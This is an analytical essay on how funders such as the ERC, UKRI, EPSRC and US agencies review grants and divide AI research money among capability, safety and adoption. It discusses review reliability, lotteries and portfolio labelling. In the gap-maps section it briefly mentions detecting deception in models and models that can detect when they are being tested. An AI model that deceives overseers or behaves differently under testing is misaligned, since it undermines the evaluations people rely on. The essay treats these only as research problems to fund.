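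AI safety does not clearly belong to any one panel. PE6 has handled at least some of it until now. In November 2026, ERC (2026) listed a PE6 Starting Grant for Ilija Bogunovic of the University of Basel, whose project AlgoAlign studies efficient ways to align language models with people's differing values. Research like this would fit well in the new panel. Another PE6 winner, Adam Dziedzic of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, will trace where the data used by generative AI comes from, a project that could belong with either AI or computer security. Legal research would probably go elsewhere, since Alina Wernick's project on regulating computers made from biological material went to a social science panel.

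The change could help alignment researchers by giving them judges who know the subject. It would also make them compete with researchers who design better learning methods, so ERC reviewers would regularly compare safety proposals with capability proposals. They would rarely compare either with adoption proposals because a biologist who wants to use AI on proteins, for example, would still apply to a life sciences panel.

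The ERC's new panel will not necessarily bring more money to AI, because the ERC divides its budget among panels roughly in proportion to how much applicants request, which keeps success rates similar across fields. If the new panel receives 200 proposals, 20 of them on safety, and can fund 12 per cent, it will award 24 grants. If the safety proposals are as good as the rest, they will win two or three. That number could double if twice as many safety researchers applied or if reviewers scored their proposals much higher, but no official would be responsible for deciding whether two or three was enough.

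### The Turing fellows and the two laboratories

UKRI decided much more of the balance in advance, when it designed two fellowship schemes. On 16 November 2026 it announced awards of more than £39 million to 20 Turing AI Fellows. Three came through the Global Fellowships, which bring leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 came through the Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, which exclude AI specialists and support researchers from other fields who would use AI. Those 17 places went to that scheme whatever the reviewers thought of the alternatives.

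Among the winners, Roisin Buckley of the University of Glasgow will use AI to study conditions under the ground and the seabed, and Neil Cummins of the London School of Economics will use it to read more than a million handwritten wills. Thiago Sogo Bezerra of King's College London will combine AI with new detectors to measure neutrinos, particles that could help officials monitor nuclear reactors. UKRI mentions nuclear safety in the announcement, but that is a use of AI for safety, not research on making AI safe. The project closest to AI safety research is led by Jocelyn Monroe of the University of Oxford, who will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. That could be useful in safety testing, where the worst failures are also rare.

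The £60 million for two AI laboratories went mainly to capability research. EPSRC had planned one laboratory, for research that companies avoid, but funded two. David Barber leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab at University College London, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Jakob Foerster leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab at Oxford, with University College London and Imperial College London.

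According to SES, SOFAIR will look for alternatives to the methods behind most current AI, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. The government's announcement, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, adds that SOFAIR's technology will be open-source and run on widely available hardware. BOLD will study systems that learn more effectively and adapt when situations change. Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC, praised the "bold, high-reward ideas" the laboratories would pursue.

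Both laboratories also want to make AI more useful to the public, so their work could help adoption. Its effect on safety is harder to predict. An AI system that needs less data might be easier to study, and outsiders can inspect open-source software. But a system that keeps adapting after its release may behave differently from the tested version. The bidders were competing to run a fundamental AI laboratory, so the reviewers had no reason to consider whether half the money would have been better spent on a third laboratory devoted to controlling such systems.

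### How good panels are at judging

Most research on grant review comes from medicine. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They gave 25 real cancer research applications to 43 experienced reviewers. On average, different reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers had to distinguish among good proposals, which is harder than telling good from bad. But panels face the same task near the funding cutoff.

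More reviewers would help. Let ρ be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from differences between proposals and not from differences between reviewers. The reliability of an average of n reviews is

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where 1 means that the average depends only on the proposal. With a ρ of 0.2, a plausible figure for grant review, three reviews give a reliability of 0.43 and eight give 0.67. It would take sixteen to reach 0.8. UKRI's explainable-AI call, in which applicants score each other's proposals, allows up to eight reviews, so it may produce a more reliable ranking than an ordinary panel with three. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they all underestimate the same unusual idea, the average will be reliably wrong.

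Discussion doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier paper from the same project, Pier and colleagues (2017) reported that discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but increased the differences between panels. A ranking can therefore partly depend on who was on the panel, even when its members agree.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) gave a more favourable account of reviewers in *Big names or big ideas*. They studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among projects with similar applicants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. Reviewers evidently saw something that was not in the applicants' records. But Li and Agha could not study rejected proposals. When Ferric Fang and two colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data for the best-scoring fifth of applications,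 they found that scores predicted productivity poorly. Panels seem better at telling strong proposals from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

Citations are also a poor measure of some safety research. A test that leads a company to withhold a dangerous model might prevent a disaster but receive only a few citations, while a faster training method could receive thousands because many more people work on training. A panel that predicts citations well could still undervalue the test.

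The best evidence on novelty comes from an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 150 short medical research proposals to 142 researchers, who each scored 15 without knowing who had written them. They measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combination of medical terms was compared with the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialism.

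Both findings matter for the ERC's new panel. Specialist judges may understand an unusual idea for controlling AI better than a database researcher would, but they may also judge it more harshly because they know the method's weaknesses. If they are equally harsh on every proposal, the ranking won't change. But if the panel had several experts on learning methods and one on alignment, the two kinds of proposal would be held to different standards.

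None of these studies tested AI safety proposals. Applying their findings to safety means extrapolating from medical research, where the methods are older and reviewers know more about what a successful project looks like. The Commission could have run such a test on the EU call with 92 fundable proposals by giving the same proposals to a second set of reviewers and counting how many of the three winners won again.

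Mistakes near the funding line can also have lasting effects. Thijs Bol and two colleagues (2018), in a study discussed by Trattner and LaRosa, compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands with almost identical scores on either side of it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that better research by the winners explained the gap. Some promising safety researchers who narrowly miss funding may leave the field.

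### Lotteries and golden tickets

Some funders have responded with part-random selection, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among those it cannot reliably separate. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this for its Explorer Grants since 2013. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants, 63 per cent of respondents favoured a lottery for those grants and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was much weaker for other kinds of grant.

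The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a more exact method, which Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and its uncertainty. The foundation can then fund proposals clearly above the funding line, reject those clearly below it and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy began a lottery trial in 2022 with its small grants for the humanities and social sciences, and has reported a wider mix of winners and institutions. These trials mostly measure who applies and who wins, and it will take much longer to learn whether the research is better or worse.

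In the invented competition above, drawing two winners at random from the top three proposals would give the safety proposal a two-in-three chance, whereas the panel's caution gave it none. In the EU's call on explainable and robust AI, a draw for three grants among the 14 proposals with at least 14 points would have given each about a 21 per cent chance. A lottery stops a panel from penalising disagreement in close cases, but it does not correct the balance between the goals. If nine in ten of the proposals near the line concern capability, about nine in ten of the winners will too.

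A golden ticket lets one reviewer choose a proposal for funding even if the rest of the panel would reject it. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme for unconventional research, in which reviewers don't know the applicants' names. The White House now wants American agencies to offer them too.

Three reviewers in the example gave the safety proposal full marks, so any of them could have rescued it. They might not have done so, because each reviewer normally has only one ticket and reads many proposals. If each of the three had a one-in-four chance of spending it on this proposal, and decided independently, the chance of a rescue would be

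1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58 per cent.

Golden tickets suit research in which a few great successes matter more than the average result. They also suit a young field, where most reviewers may be wrong in the same way. But they help any divisive proposal, including one for a new kind of AI system that two reviewers consider dangerous. In a small field such as alignment, the reviewer who uses the ticket is also quite likely to know the applicant. A funder could reduce the risk of favouritism by requiring that reviewer to declare any connection and publish the reasons for using the ticket. Those reasons would also be a useful record, since panels seldom explain why they preferred one proposal to another.

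UKRI plans to test a third approach. In the changes it introduced from October 2026, UKRI includes a trial of "weighted multi-criteria" assessment, which should balance excellence with the strategic aims of each call. Programme directors will also have more freedom to choose how to assess proposals. A director could use this to give safety an explicit weight. Suppose reviewers also scored the proposals for their contribution to safety, and gave the hidden-abilities proposal 6 and the cheaper training method 4. If w is the weight on that score, the safety proposal wins when

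4.95 × (1 − w) + 6w > 5.00 × (1 − w) + 4w,

which is true for any w above about 2.4 per cent. Even a tiny weight can decide a close competition, so the director should publish it before anyone applies.

### When AI rejects the proposals

Funders are looking for faster ways to assess applications because they receive more of them and award fewer grants. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants halved. If both figures cover the same schemes, the average chance of success fell by more than 70 per cent, for example from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Michael Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) reports that its chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when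 he set the target.

Some of UKRI's remedies give universities or its own staff more say in which proposals reach expert review. It will limit applications to more of its popular calls, often by letting each university submit only a few. Salmon notes that, according to an evidence review for UKRI, universities may be less experienced at selecting proposals, which can lead to worse decisions. A university committee that has to choose one AI proposal will probably pick the one most likely to win funding, so a new safety project may never reach a national panel. UKRI will also test whether its own staff can reject weak applications before review.

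CRANE went further in its summer 2026 call for pilot projects. It had about £580,000, enough for eleven projects at the maximum of £50,000 each, and accepted applications until 31 July. On 25 September, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before anyone read them. Academics were dismayed and criticised both UKRI and the network.

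CRANE had warned applicants that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment". In the same paragraph, it promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions. Many applicants would reasonably have taken this to mean that a person would look at every proposal. The call also invited safety research on keeping meaningful human control over AI systems and on avoiding automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AI may well have rejected some proposals to study this bias.

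CRANE agreed on 5 October to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). It had planned to tell applicants the result by 11 September and start projects between October and December, so the second review used up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

There is a reasonable case for what CRANE was trying to do. Most applicants lose in any heavily contested call, and reviewers spend unpaid days on proposals that have no chance. A tool that reliably found the weakest half would save that time and do little harm. But funders can't tell whether the tool is reliable unless people read some of the proposals it rejects. They could read a random sample. If the tool rejected 50 proposals, five of which deserved funding, a sample of ten would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of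 the five. CRANE's second review could be a much better test if CRANE publishes how many of the rejected proposals the human reviewers would fund.

In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council's Scientific Council forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it instead of reading it, even if the model runs on their own computer. Reviewers may use AI to improve their grammar or search for information on a topic. The rule protects applicants from careless reviewing and keeps their ideas confidential, but it does not make reviewers agree with each other more often.

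UKRI has begun to test AI on past applications, where mistakes cannot affect who gets a grant. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project worth about £200,000, led by Francesco Osborne of the Open University. His team will try AI in four roles: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining human reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. Another UKRI trial will compare AI's conclusions with the decisions people made.

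However, past decisions are an unreliable standard. If human reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, a tool that matched them perfectly would also copy their chance preferences and any bias against unusual ideas. It might reject the safety proposal in the table for the same reason the panel did. Researchers could learn more by checking whether AI and human reviewers make different mistakes, because a third reviewer is most useful when it finds what the other two missed.

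## Portfolio review

A portfolio review covers all of a funder's competitions, whereas an expert panel ranks a few dozen proposals from one competition, and its members rarely know what the others have funded. In a review, officials label every grant, add up the money under each label, compare the totals with the funder's aims, and decide which areas should grow, hold steady or shrink. Labels for capability, safety and adoption would show what the funder spends on each goal. Funders usually label grants by scientific field instead, which hides most of how they divide money among the three.

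### How EPSRC sorted 111 fields

EPSRC began its best-known review, Shaping Capability, as it faced four years of cuts. Its resource budget, which pays for most grants, would fall by 3 per cent and its capital budget by 30 per cent. Jump reported in *EPSRC starts to impose order on its universe* (2011) that the council wanted to protect its strongest and most important fields instead of cutting all of them equally.

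Staff divided the portfolio into 111 fields. For each field, they recorded the number of academics and the amount that EPSRC and other funders spent. They also asked universities about their investment plans. They judged quality from citations, international reviews and the scores of a national research assessment. They judged national importance from a field's effect on the economy, potential to create new industries, help with social problems and value to other disciplines. After 18 months EPSRC announced the 29 clearest decisions. Seven fields would grow, seven would shrink and the rest would stay as they were. The chair of an EPSRC advisory panel said no change would exceed "10 or 20 per cent".

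EPSRC consulted learned societies and industrialists about what should count as quality and importance, but did not ask them which fields should grow. Its chief executive, David Delpy, argued that a chemistry department could tell him about chemistry but not about its importance relative to other subjects. EPSRC left that comparison largely to its own staff and advisers. Similarly, in AI, alignment researchers can rank alignment projects but have no special knowledge of what a hospital would gain from better software, so someone outside both groups has to make the comparison.

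David Price, then vice-provost for research at University College London, found EPSRC's ideas of quality and importance ill-defined. He advised it to fund the best researchers whatever their field. Officials would not have had to compare fields, but those that already had many strong researchers would have received most of the money, and a young field such as AI safety would have done badly.

Even a field labelled "Maintain" faced a cut in real terms, Delpy explained in *EPSRC Delivery Plan* (2012), because it kept its share of a shrinking budget. With a 3 per cent cash cut over four years and inflation of, say, 3 per cent a year, such a field would have lost about 14 per cent of its buying power. Delpy also said that EPSRC had no funding targets and would not stop funding any area altogether.

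On 15 May 2012 about 80 physicists and chemists paraded a coffin and a horse-drawn hearse down Whitehall to Downing Street. They were protesting against EPSRC policies, according to *Scientists protest to protect research* (2012), a report in Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper. The council had stopped funding PhD students through research grants, limited fellowships to chosen subjects, barred the resubmission of most rejected proposals, and made applicants explain how their work might meet national needs over the next 10 to 50 years. Tony Barrett, the Imperial chemist who organised the protest, called this "Stalinist collectivization of science".

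The marchers were about 1 per cent of the 8,000 researchers whom EPSRC funded. Barrett said that colleagues had stayed away for fear of harming their next proposal, while the Cambridge physicist Athene Donald said that many scientists disagreed with the stunt. But opposition extended beyond the march. The London Mathematical Society's *A letter has been sent to EPSRC* publicised a call to pause the exercise, and 77 scientists, including the Nobel laureate Harry Kroto, complained in an open letter that "unqualified EPSRC staff" were making funding decisions. The Royal Academy of Engineering was more sympathetic to steering. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to researchers’ protest over EPSRC funding*, the academy's senior vice-president, William Wakeham, wanted adequate support for areas of relative strength and a better connection to industrial strategy.

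### The second attempt, and the AI fields

EPSRC repeated the exercise under the name Balancing Capability, which EPSRC (2022) described as its tool for keeping a balanced portfolio. This time it consulted for 18 months and received more than 1,000 submissions. *EPSRC unveils results of balancing exercise* (2017), a *Research Fortnight* article reprinted by the University of Lincoln, reports that 12 of the 111 fields would receive a larger share of the money, nine a smaller share and 90 the same share.

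EPSRC published an amount for only one of these fields, medical imaging, whose portfolio would fall by about a fifth over five years, from £92 million to £73 million. This seems inconsistent with the deputy chief executive's earlier assurance that no field would grow or shrink by more than 2 or 3 per cent, unless he meant a percentage of a larger total than the field's own portfolio.

The review also had much less power over individual grants than in 2011, when EPSRC planned for panels to give national importance and excellence equal weight. By 2017 national importance was a secondary criterion, and the chief executive, Philip Nelson, said that panels would consider a field's label only to break a tie between two excellent proposals. Nicholson and Salisbury (2017), in *Introduction to EPSRC strategy and application process*, told applicants that the written strategy for each field was a suggestion,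 not an instruction.

A label can still change a field without affecting panels' funding decisions. Mark Blamire, a Cambridge materials scientist, feared that a "reduce" label would discourage applications in superconductivity, his field, and shrink it faster than EPSRC intended. A "grow" label presumably has the opposite effect. If EPSRC announced that it wanted more AI safety research, university departments might hire for it before funding increased.

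Two of the 12 growing fields were robotics and natural language processing, which teaches computers to handle human language. The second was a good choice, because four months later Google researchers published the transformer, which made the field central to AI. EPSRC had valued it mainly for better interfaces and for extracting knowledge from text. UKRI's current strategy for the field, *Natural language processing*, says that Britain has a few world-leading groups but too little capacity, and that universities struggle to keep staff whom companies want to hire. EPSRC could identify a promising field, but a slightly larger share of its budget could not have kept those researchers in universities.

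In July 2018 EPSRC replaced the periodic review with continuous monitoring. According to UKRI's *Managing our portfolio and priorities*, EPSRC has updated the strategies of 23 fields since 2019 and closed three, including resource efficiency. Officials decided that resource efficiency was a reason for doing research rather than a field, because it was secondary in every proposal that mentioned it. Existing grants continued, but EPSRC stopped keeping a separate total for the subject. The closure is a warning for anyone who wants a separate heading for AI safety, because safety would also count as secondary in many safety proposals, including Yao's work on the internal workings of coding models.

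EPSRC's AI strategy puts nearly all research other than applications in one field. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence technologies* covers basic advances in learning and planning, calls explainability "key", and asks researchers to consider how to verify systems whose safety matters. Most applications belong to other fields, such as health. Money could therefore move between capability and safety research without changing the total for any EPSRC field. UKRI last updated the strategy in April 2026, but it still relies on the 2017 industrial strategy and the 2018 AI Sector Deal. Its one useful rule for dividing the money is that British academics should not try to imitate industry.

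### What a labelling rule does to the total

EPSRC publishes several counts of its grants. Its list by research topic shows 378 grants worth £986 million under artificial intelligence. EPSRC says this is not its level of investment in AI, because the list counts a grant's full value under every topic that applies. For example, accelerator research, B physics (a branch of particle physics) and data handling each have one grant worth exactly £5,701,219, which is almost certainly the same grant counted three times.

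In a second list, by research area, EPSRC divides each grant's value among its areas but counts the grant once in each. In a third, by socio-economic theme, EPSRC uses full values again and warns readers not to add them up or compare them. The first list has no topic for AI safety. Its only topic with "safety" in the name is the safety and reliability of industrial plant, which has one grant.

An invented portfolio shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a funder has 100 AI grants of £1 million each.

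| Grants (invented) | Number | Safety words in the summary | Main purpose | Share of the work that is AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing of models | 6 | Yes | Safety | 100% |
| Mathematical checks on systems that learn | 4 | No | Safety | 100% |
| Interpretability, aimed mostly at better models | 20 | Yes | Capability | 40% |
| AI for safer roads and hospitals | 10 | Yes | Adoption | 0% |
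| Everything else | 60 | No | Capability or adoption | 0% |

Under keyword labelling, a computer searches the summaries for safety words and finds 6 + 20 + 10 = 36 grants, so safety's share is 36 per cent. Under main-purpose labelling, an official files each grant under one goal, and the share is 6 + 4 = 10 per cent. Under fractional labelling, the official splits each grant among the goals according to the work it contains, and the share is 6 + 4 + 20 × 0.4 = 18 per cent. A funder that had promised a third of its money to safety would have kept that promise only under keyword labelling, and would have fallen far short under the other two methods.

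Keyword labelling takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it wrongly includes ten grants on road and hospital safety and misses four on mathematical checks. Officials can correct for these errors by reading a sample. If about 72 per cent of the sampled grants with safety words, and about 6 per cent of the other sampled grants, involve some AI safety research, they can estimate the total as 36 × 0.72 + 64 × 0.06, or about 30 grants. They would still have to decide how much of each grant to count.

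Main-purpose totals add up to 100 per cent, which is convenient for a minister, but they leave out all the safety work in the 20 interpretability grants. Fractional labelling includes that work but requires a judgement about each grant. If another official put safety at 20 per cent of the interpretability work, the safety total would be 14 per cent, and if they put it at 60 per cent, the total would be 22 per cent. Those differences are smaller than the gaps between the totals under the three rules.

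A funder can still track trends with an imperfect rule if it uses the same one in every review. In this example, switching from main purpose to keywords between reviews would more than triple the safety share without any new grants. The funder could also publish all three totals, which would take little extra work once officials had read the grants.

### The federal account of AI research

The US government publishes a much larger account, which it must by law send to Congress every year. The fiscal 2026 version, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), reports that the White House requested $7.8 billion for computing and networking research, including $2.8 billion for AI. The council published these figures in May 2026, a year after the request went to Congress and seven months into the fiscal year,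 and agencies may have received different amounts.

The AI figure has two parts. Programmes devoted to AI account for $1,834 million. The other $989 million is the part of other programmes that agencies judge relevant to AI, such as robotics or the management of large datasets. Earlier years appear beside the request, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
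|---|---|---|---|
| AI programmes | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI parts of other programmes | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| All AI research | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |
| All computing and networking research | 11,218 | 11,631 | 7,832 |

The request would cut AI research by about 33 per cent from the 2025 estimate, the same as computing and networking as a whole, so AI's share of the total would stay at 36 per cent. On these figures, the White House did not protect AI research as a whole at the expense of other computing, although the council describes the AI money as a targeted strategy that reflects national priorities. It did shield the dedicated AI programmes somewhat, cutting them by 22 per cent. The council attributes the reductions partly to savings and partly to the budget process, in which agencies tend to spend more on popular fields than the president requests.

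The second part of the AI figure is a rough estimate. More than half of it, $576 million, comes from the NIH, which attributed 40.3 per cent of its spending on large-scale data to AI in each year from 2024 to 2026. Its percentages for the other fields hardly change either. The NIH has probably applied fixed shares instead of counting grants. If so, the account would not show whether many more of its data researchers had started using AI.

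The council lists six focus areas for federal AI research, which together cover capability, safety and adoption. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes the interpretability, controllability and steerability that Vought and Kratsios named in their 2025 memo. The others are next-generation AI, collaboration between people and AI, datasets and test facilities, standards and evaluation, and partnerships. But the tables divide the money only by agency and by twelve broad fields, one of which is AI, so they give no amount for any of the six focus areas.

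The closest figure to a safety total is the $65.6 million that agencies count as the AI part of cybersecurity research. It is a poor substitute because it probably includes AI that defends ordinary computers, and it leaves out any interpretability research that agencies report under AI itself. NIST, which houses CAISI, has $47.8 million for AI, but that also covers standards that companies want for commercial reasons.

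Agencies could fill this gap without a new system. They already estimate how much of their spending in eleven other fields concerns AI, and they could similarly estimate how their AI spending divides among six focus areas. The estimates would be crude, and some would no doubt be fixed percentages. But Congress would learn whether the government spends closer to $30 million or $300 million a year on making AI systems secure and controllable, which the present account does not show.

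### Attempts to measure the shares

Outside researchers have come closer than governments to measuring funding shares, although most have counted AI as a whole. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 235,692 competitive grants from 45 US agencies between 2017 and May 2023. It used a commercial database that had sorted the grants into research fields by computer. The field of AI and image processing contained 19,459 grants and accounted for 8 to 9 per cent of grants each year and about 8 per cent of the money. Its share did not rise over the period, even though politicians were talking about AI much more by the end of it.

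AI made up 28 per cent of the Navy's grants, 13 per cent of NSF's and 2 per cent of the NIH's. Companies received 23 per cent of AI grants, compared with 6 per cent of grants in all other fields. Because the database classified grants by subject rather than by goal, the company grants cannot be assumed to fund adoption. A company may just as well receive money to design a better algorithm or to test one for faults.

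The OECD's keyword search for AI projects would be easier to adapt. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* uses it to estimate both the number of projects and the money involved. Searching those projects again with a list of safety keywords would give a safety share. This share would have the same faults as the keyword labelling in the invented portfolio, and the OECD would need to read a sample of projects in each country, since funders describe similar work differently.

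The best-known estimate of safety's share of AI research counts papers rather than funding. In 2024 Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety research made up about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022, although the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over those years. That period ended before most of today's public safety programmes existed. The estimate also gives a theoretical paper by two people the same weight as one that needed a supercomputer, so safety's share of a funder's spending could be well above or below 2 per cent.

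Published figures allow a rough estimate of safety's share of AI spending at one funder, NSF. It planned to award $10 million a year, partly with donors' money, through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme reserved for safety research. That equals about 1.8 per cent of the $550 million it spent on AI programmes in fiscal 2024. This is a minimum for safety research as a whole, because ordinary NSF schemes also fund work such as Yao's. If that work received three times as much as the reserved programme, the total share would be about 7 per cent. A few people could find the actual share by reading grant summaries for a few weeks, and the result would be more useful for deciding what NSF should do next than any estimate based on papers.

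### Dividing the money so that the last pound does equal good

A funder can judge the size of a safety reserve by whether the last pound spent there does as much good as the last pound spent elsewhere. The same test works for capability and adoption. An accurate total of spending on a goal is not enough to judge whether that spending is too high or too low.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each doubling of the money for a goal brings the same extra benefit. This is what economists call logarithmic returns, and it captures the idea that a funder picks the best projects first. Let x be the money for a goal and w the weight the funder gives that goal, with the subscripts c, s and a for capability, safety and adoption. The total benefit is

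w_c ln(x_c) + w_s ln(x_s) + w_a ln(x_a).

The last pound for a goal then adds w/x. Setting this equal for all three goals, within a total budget B, gives

x_s = B × w_s / (w_c + w_s + w_a),

and likewise for the other two, so each goal's share of the money is its share of the weights.

A funder with £100 million and weights of 5 for capability, 2 for safety and 3 for adoption should spend £50 million, £20 million and £30 million on them respectively. The last million pounds adds 0.1 units of benefit in each area (5/50, 2/20 and 3/30), so moving money between areas would reduce the total benefit. A second official who thinks safety more urgent might choose weights of 2, 5 and 3, and would spend £20 million, £50 million and £30 million. Both calculations are correct, but the officials disagree about how much doubling safety research is worth compared with doubling capability research, which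 they can't settle by counting grants.

The calculation also works backwards. If a funder spends £70 million on capability, £10 million on safety and £20 million on adoption, it is acting as if the weights were 7, 1 and 2. A reviewer could ask the funder's board whether it agrees that doubling its capability research would be worth seven times as much as doubling its safety research. EPSRC compared its fields for quality and national importance, but deciding that one field should grow does not establish how much more a doubling there is worth than a doubling elsewhere. The implied weights would also depend on how officials labelled the grants. In the invented portfolio of 100 grants, the weight on safety would be 10, 18 or 36 per cent of the total, depending on the labelling rule.

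If benefit rises with the square root of the money, returns fall off more slowly than logarithmic returns do, and the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Weights of 5, 2 and 3 would then give safety about 11 per cent instead of 20. If returns fall off faster than logarithmic returns, the shares move closer together. Some safety work may also achieve nothing below a minimum sum, such as the cost of running a large model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing a funder's assumptions than for setting its budget.

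Spending by others can completely change how a funder should divide its budget. Suppose companies already spend £900 million on capability, £20 million on safety and £80 million on adoption, and that a private pound achieves as much as a public one. The funder with weights of 5, 2 and 3 should now add these sums to its own before comparing the goals. Capability already has more than its share, so the funder should spend nothing on it, even though it has the highest weight. Dividing the other £200 million, private and public, in the ratio 2 to 3 gives safety £80 million and adoption £120 million. The funder pays £60 million of the safety total and £40 million of the adoption total.

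That result is too strong for real capability research, because companies and public funders do different work. A university laboratory looking for an alternative to today's methods may add something that another company laboratory would not, so EPSRC's advice not to imitate industry makes sense. But the calculation does show that reviewing only the funder's own grants is not enough, however carefully they are labelled, because the value of the next pound depends on what everyone else is spending.

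In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the regulator of an AI company faces a similar problem, because extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it only from customers is better if the company can quickly switch its computing power to serving them once capability research is finished, because slowing that research would then delay a large benefit. Otherwise it is better to take some from capability research too. In the model's main scenario, using computing power taken from customers for extra safety research, concentrated early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

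The scenario in this model limits customers' losses to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have had during the period, and the regulator makes the danger as small as it can within that limit, rather than weighing safety against everything else. The value judgement lies in the choice of limit, and a regulator that allowed a larger loss would reduce the danger further. A public funder could state its judgement in the same way, for example by deciding how much it would let the spread of AI in hospitals slow for the sake of better testing. Officials may find that easier to discuss than a weight of 2 or 5 on safety.

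The labelling problem also affects the model. Committing to a fixed share for safety has little downside if safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, the regulator needs to know by how much before it can judge which divisions between the two are acceptable, and safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research inside a company.

### Gap maps

In a July 2026 memo, Kratsios and Vought at the White House asked American agencies to try a review that also covers money from other funders. With help from companies, universities and philanthropists, agencies would keep "gap maps" that compare grants with unsolved problems. The maps should identify unmet needs, duplicated work and new opportunities, and officials would use them to decide what to fund and which kind of grant to use.

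A gap map for AI might list problems, such as detecting deception in models or cutting the cost of training, and show what the government, companies and philanthropists spend on each. In 2011, EPSRC recorded how much other funders spent on each field, but not on each problem. The difference is important for AI safety because a single field called artificial intelligence looks very well funded, while work on testing models that can detect when they are being tested might receive almost no funding.

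Agencies could build on the 15 challenges DARPA has published for AI Forge and the 105 areas of safety research that O'Brien and colleagues have rated. Data on spending would be harder to collect, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety and have some reason to exaggerate it. Agencies would also need a rule for labelling both private spending and their own.

A gap in the portfolio map is not always worth funding, because researchers may not know how to start on the problem or a grant of ordinary size may achieve little. Duplication can also be worth funding. Although it may be wasteful for three laboratories to design the same chip, independent tests of the same model by three laboratories may find faults that one would miss.

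Officials could still use a map to bring back interpretability and control, which the White House dropped from its priorities for 2028. NSF covers computer science, where understanding what large models do is an unsolved problem, so an NSF official could put that problem on the map and cite the memo in support.

Under the memo, agencies need only "assess whether to establish" gap maps and other research-on-research functions, where appropriate. The largest agencies' action plans were due in October and had to give specific steps, a timetable and the responsible office for each of the memo's practices, but they go to Kratsios and Vought at the White House, not to the public. An agency could therefore map the gaps in AI research and use the map to divide hundreds of millions of dollars without telling applicants which problems were on it.
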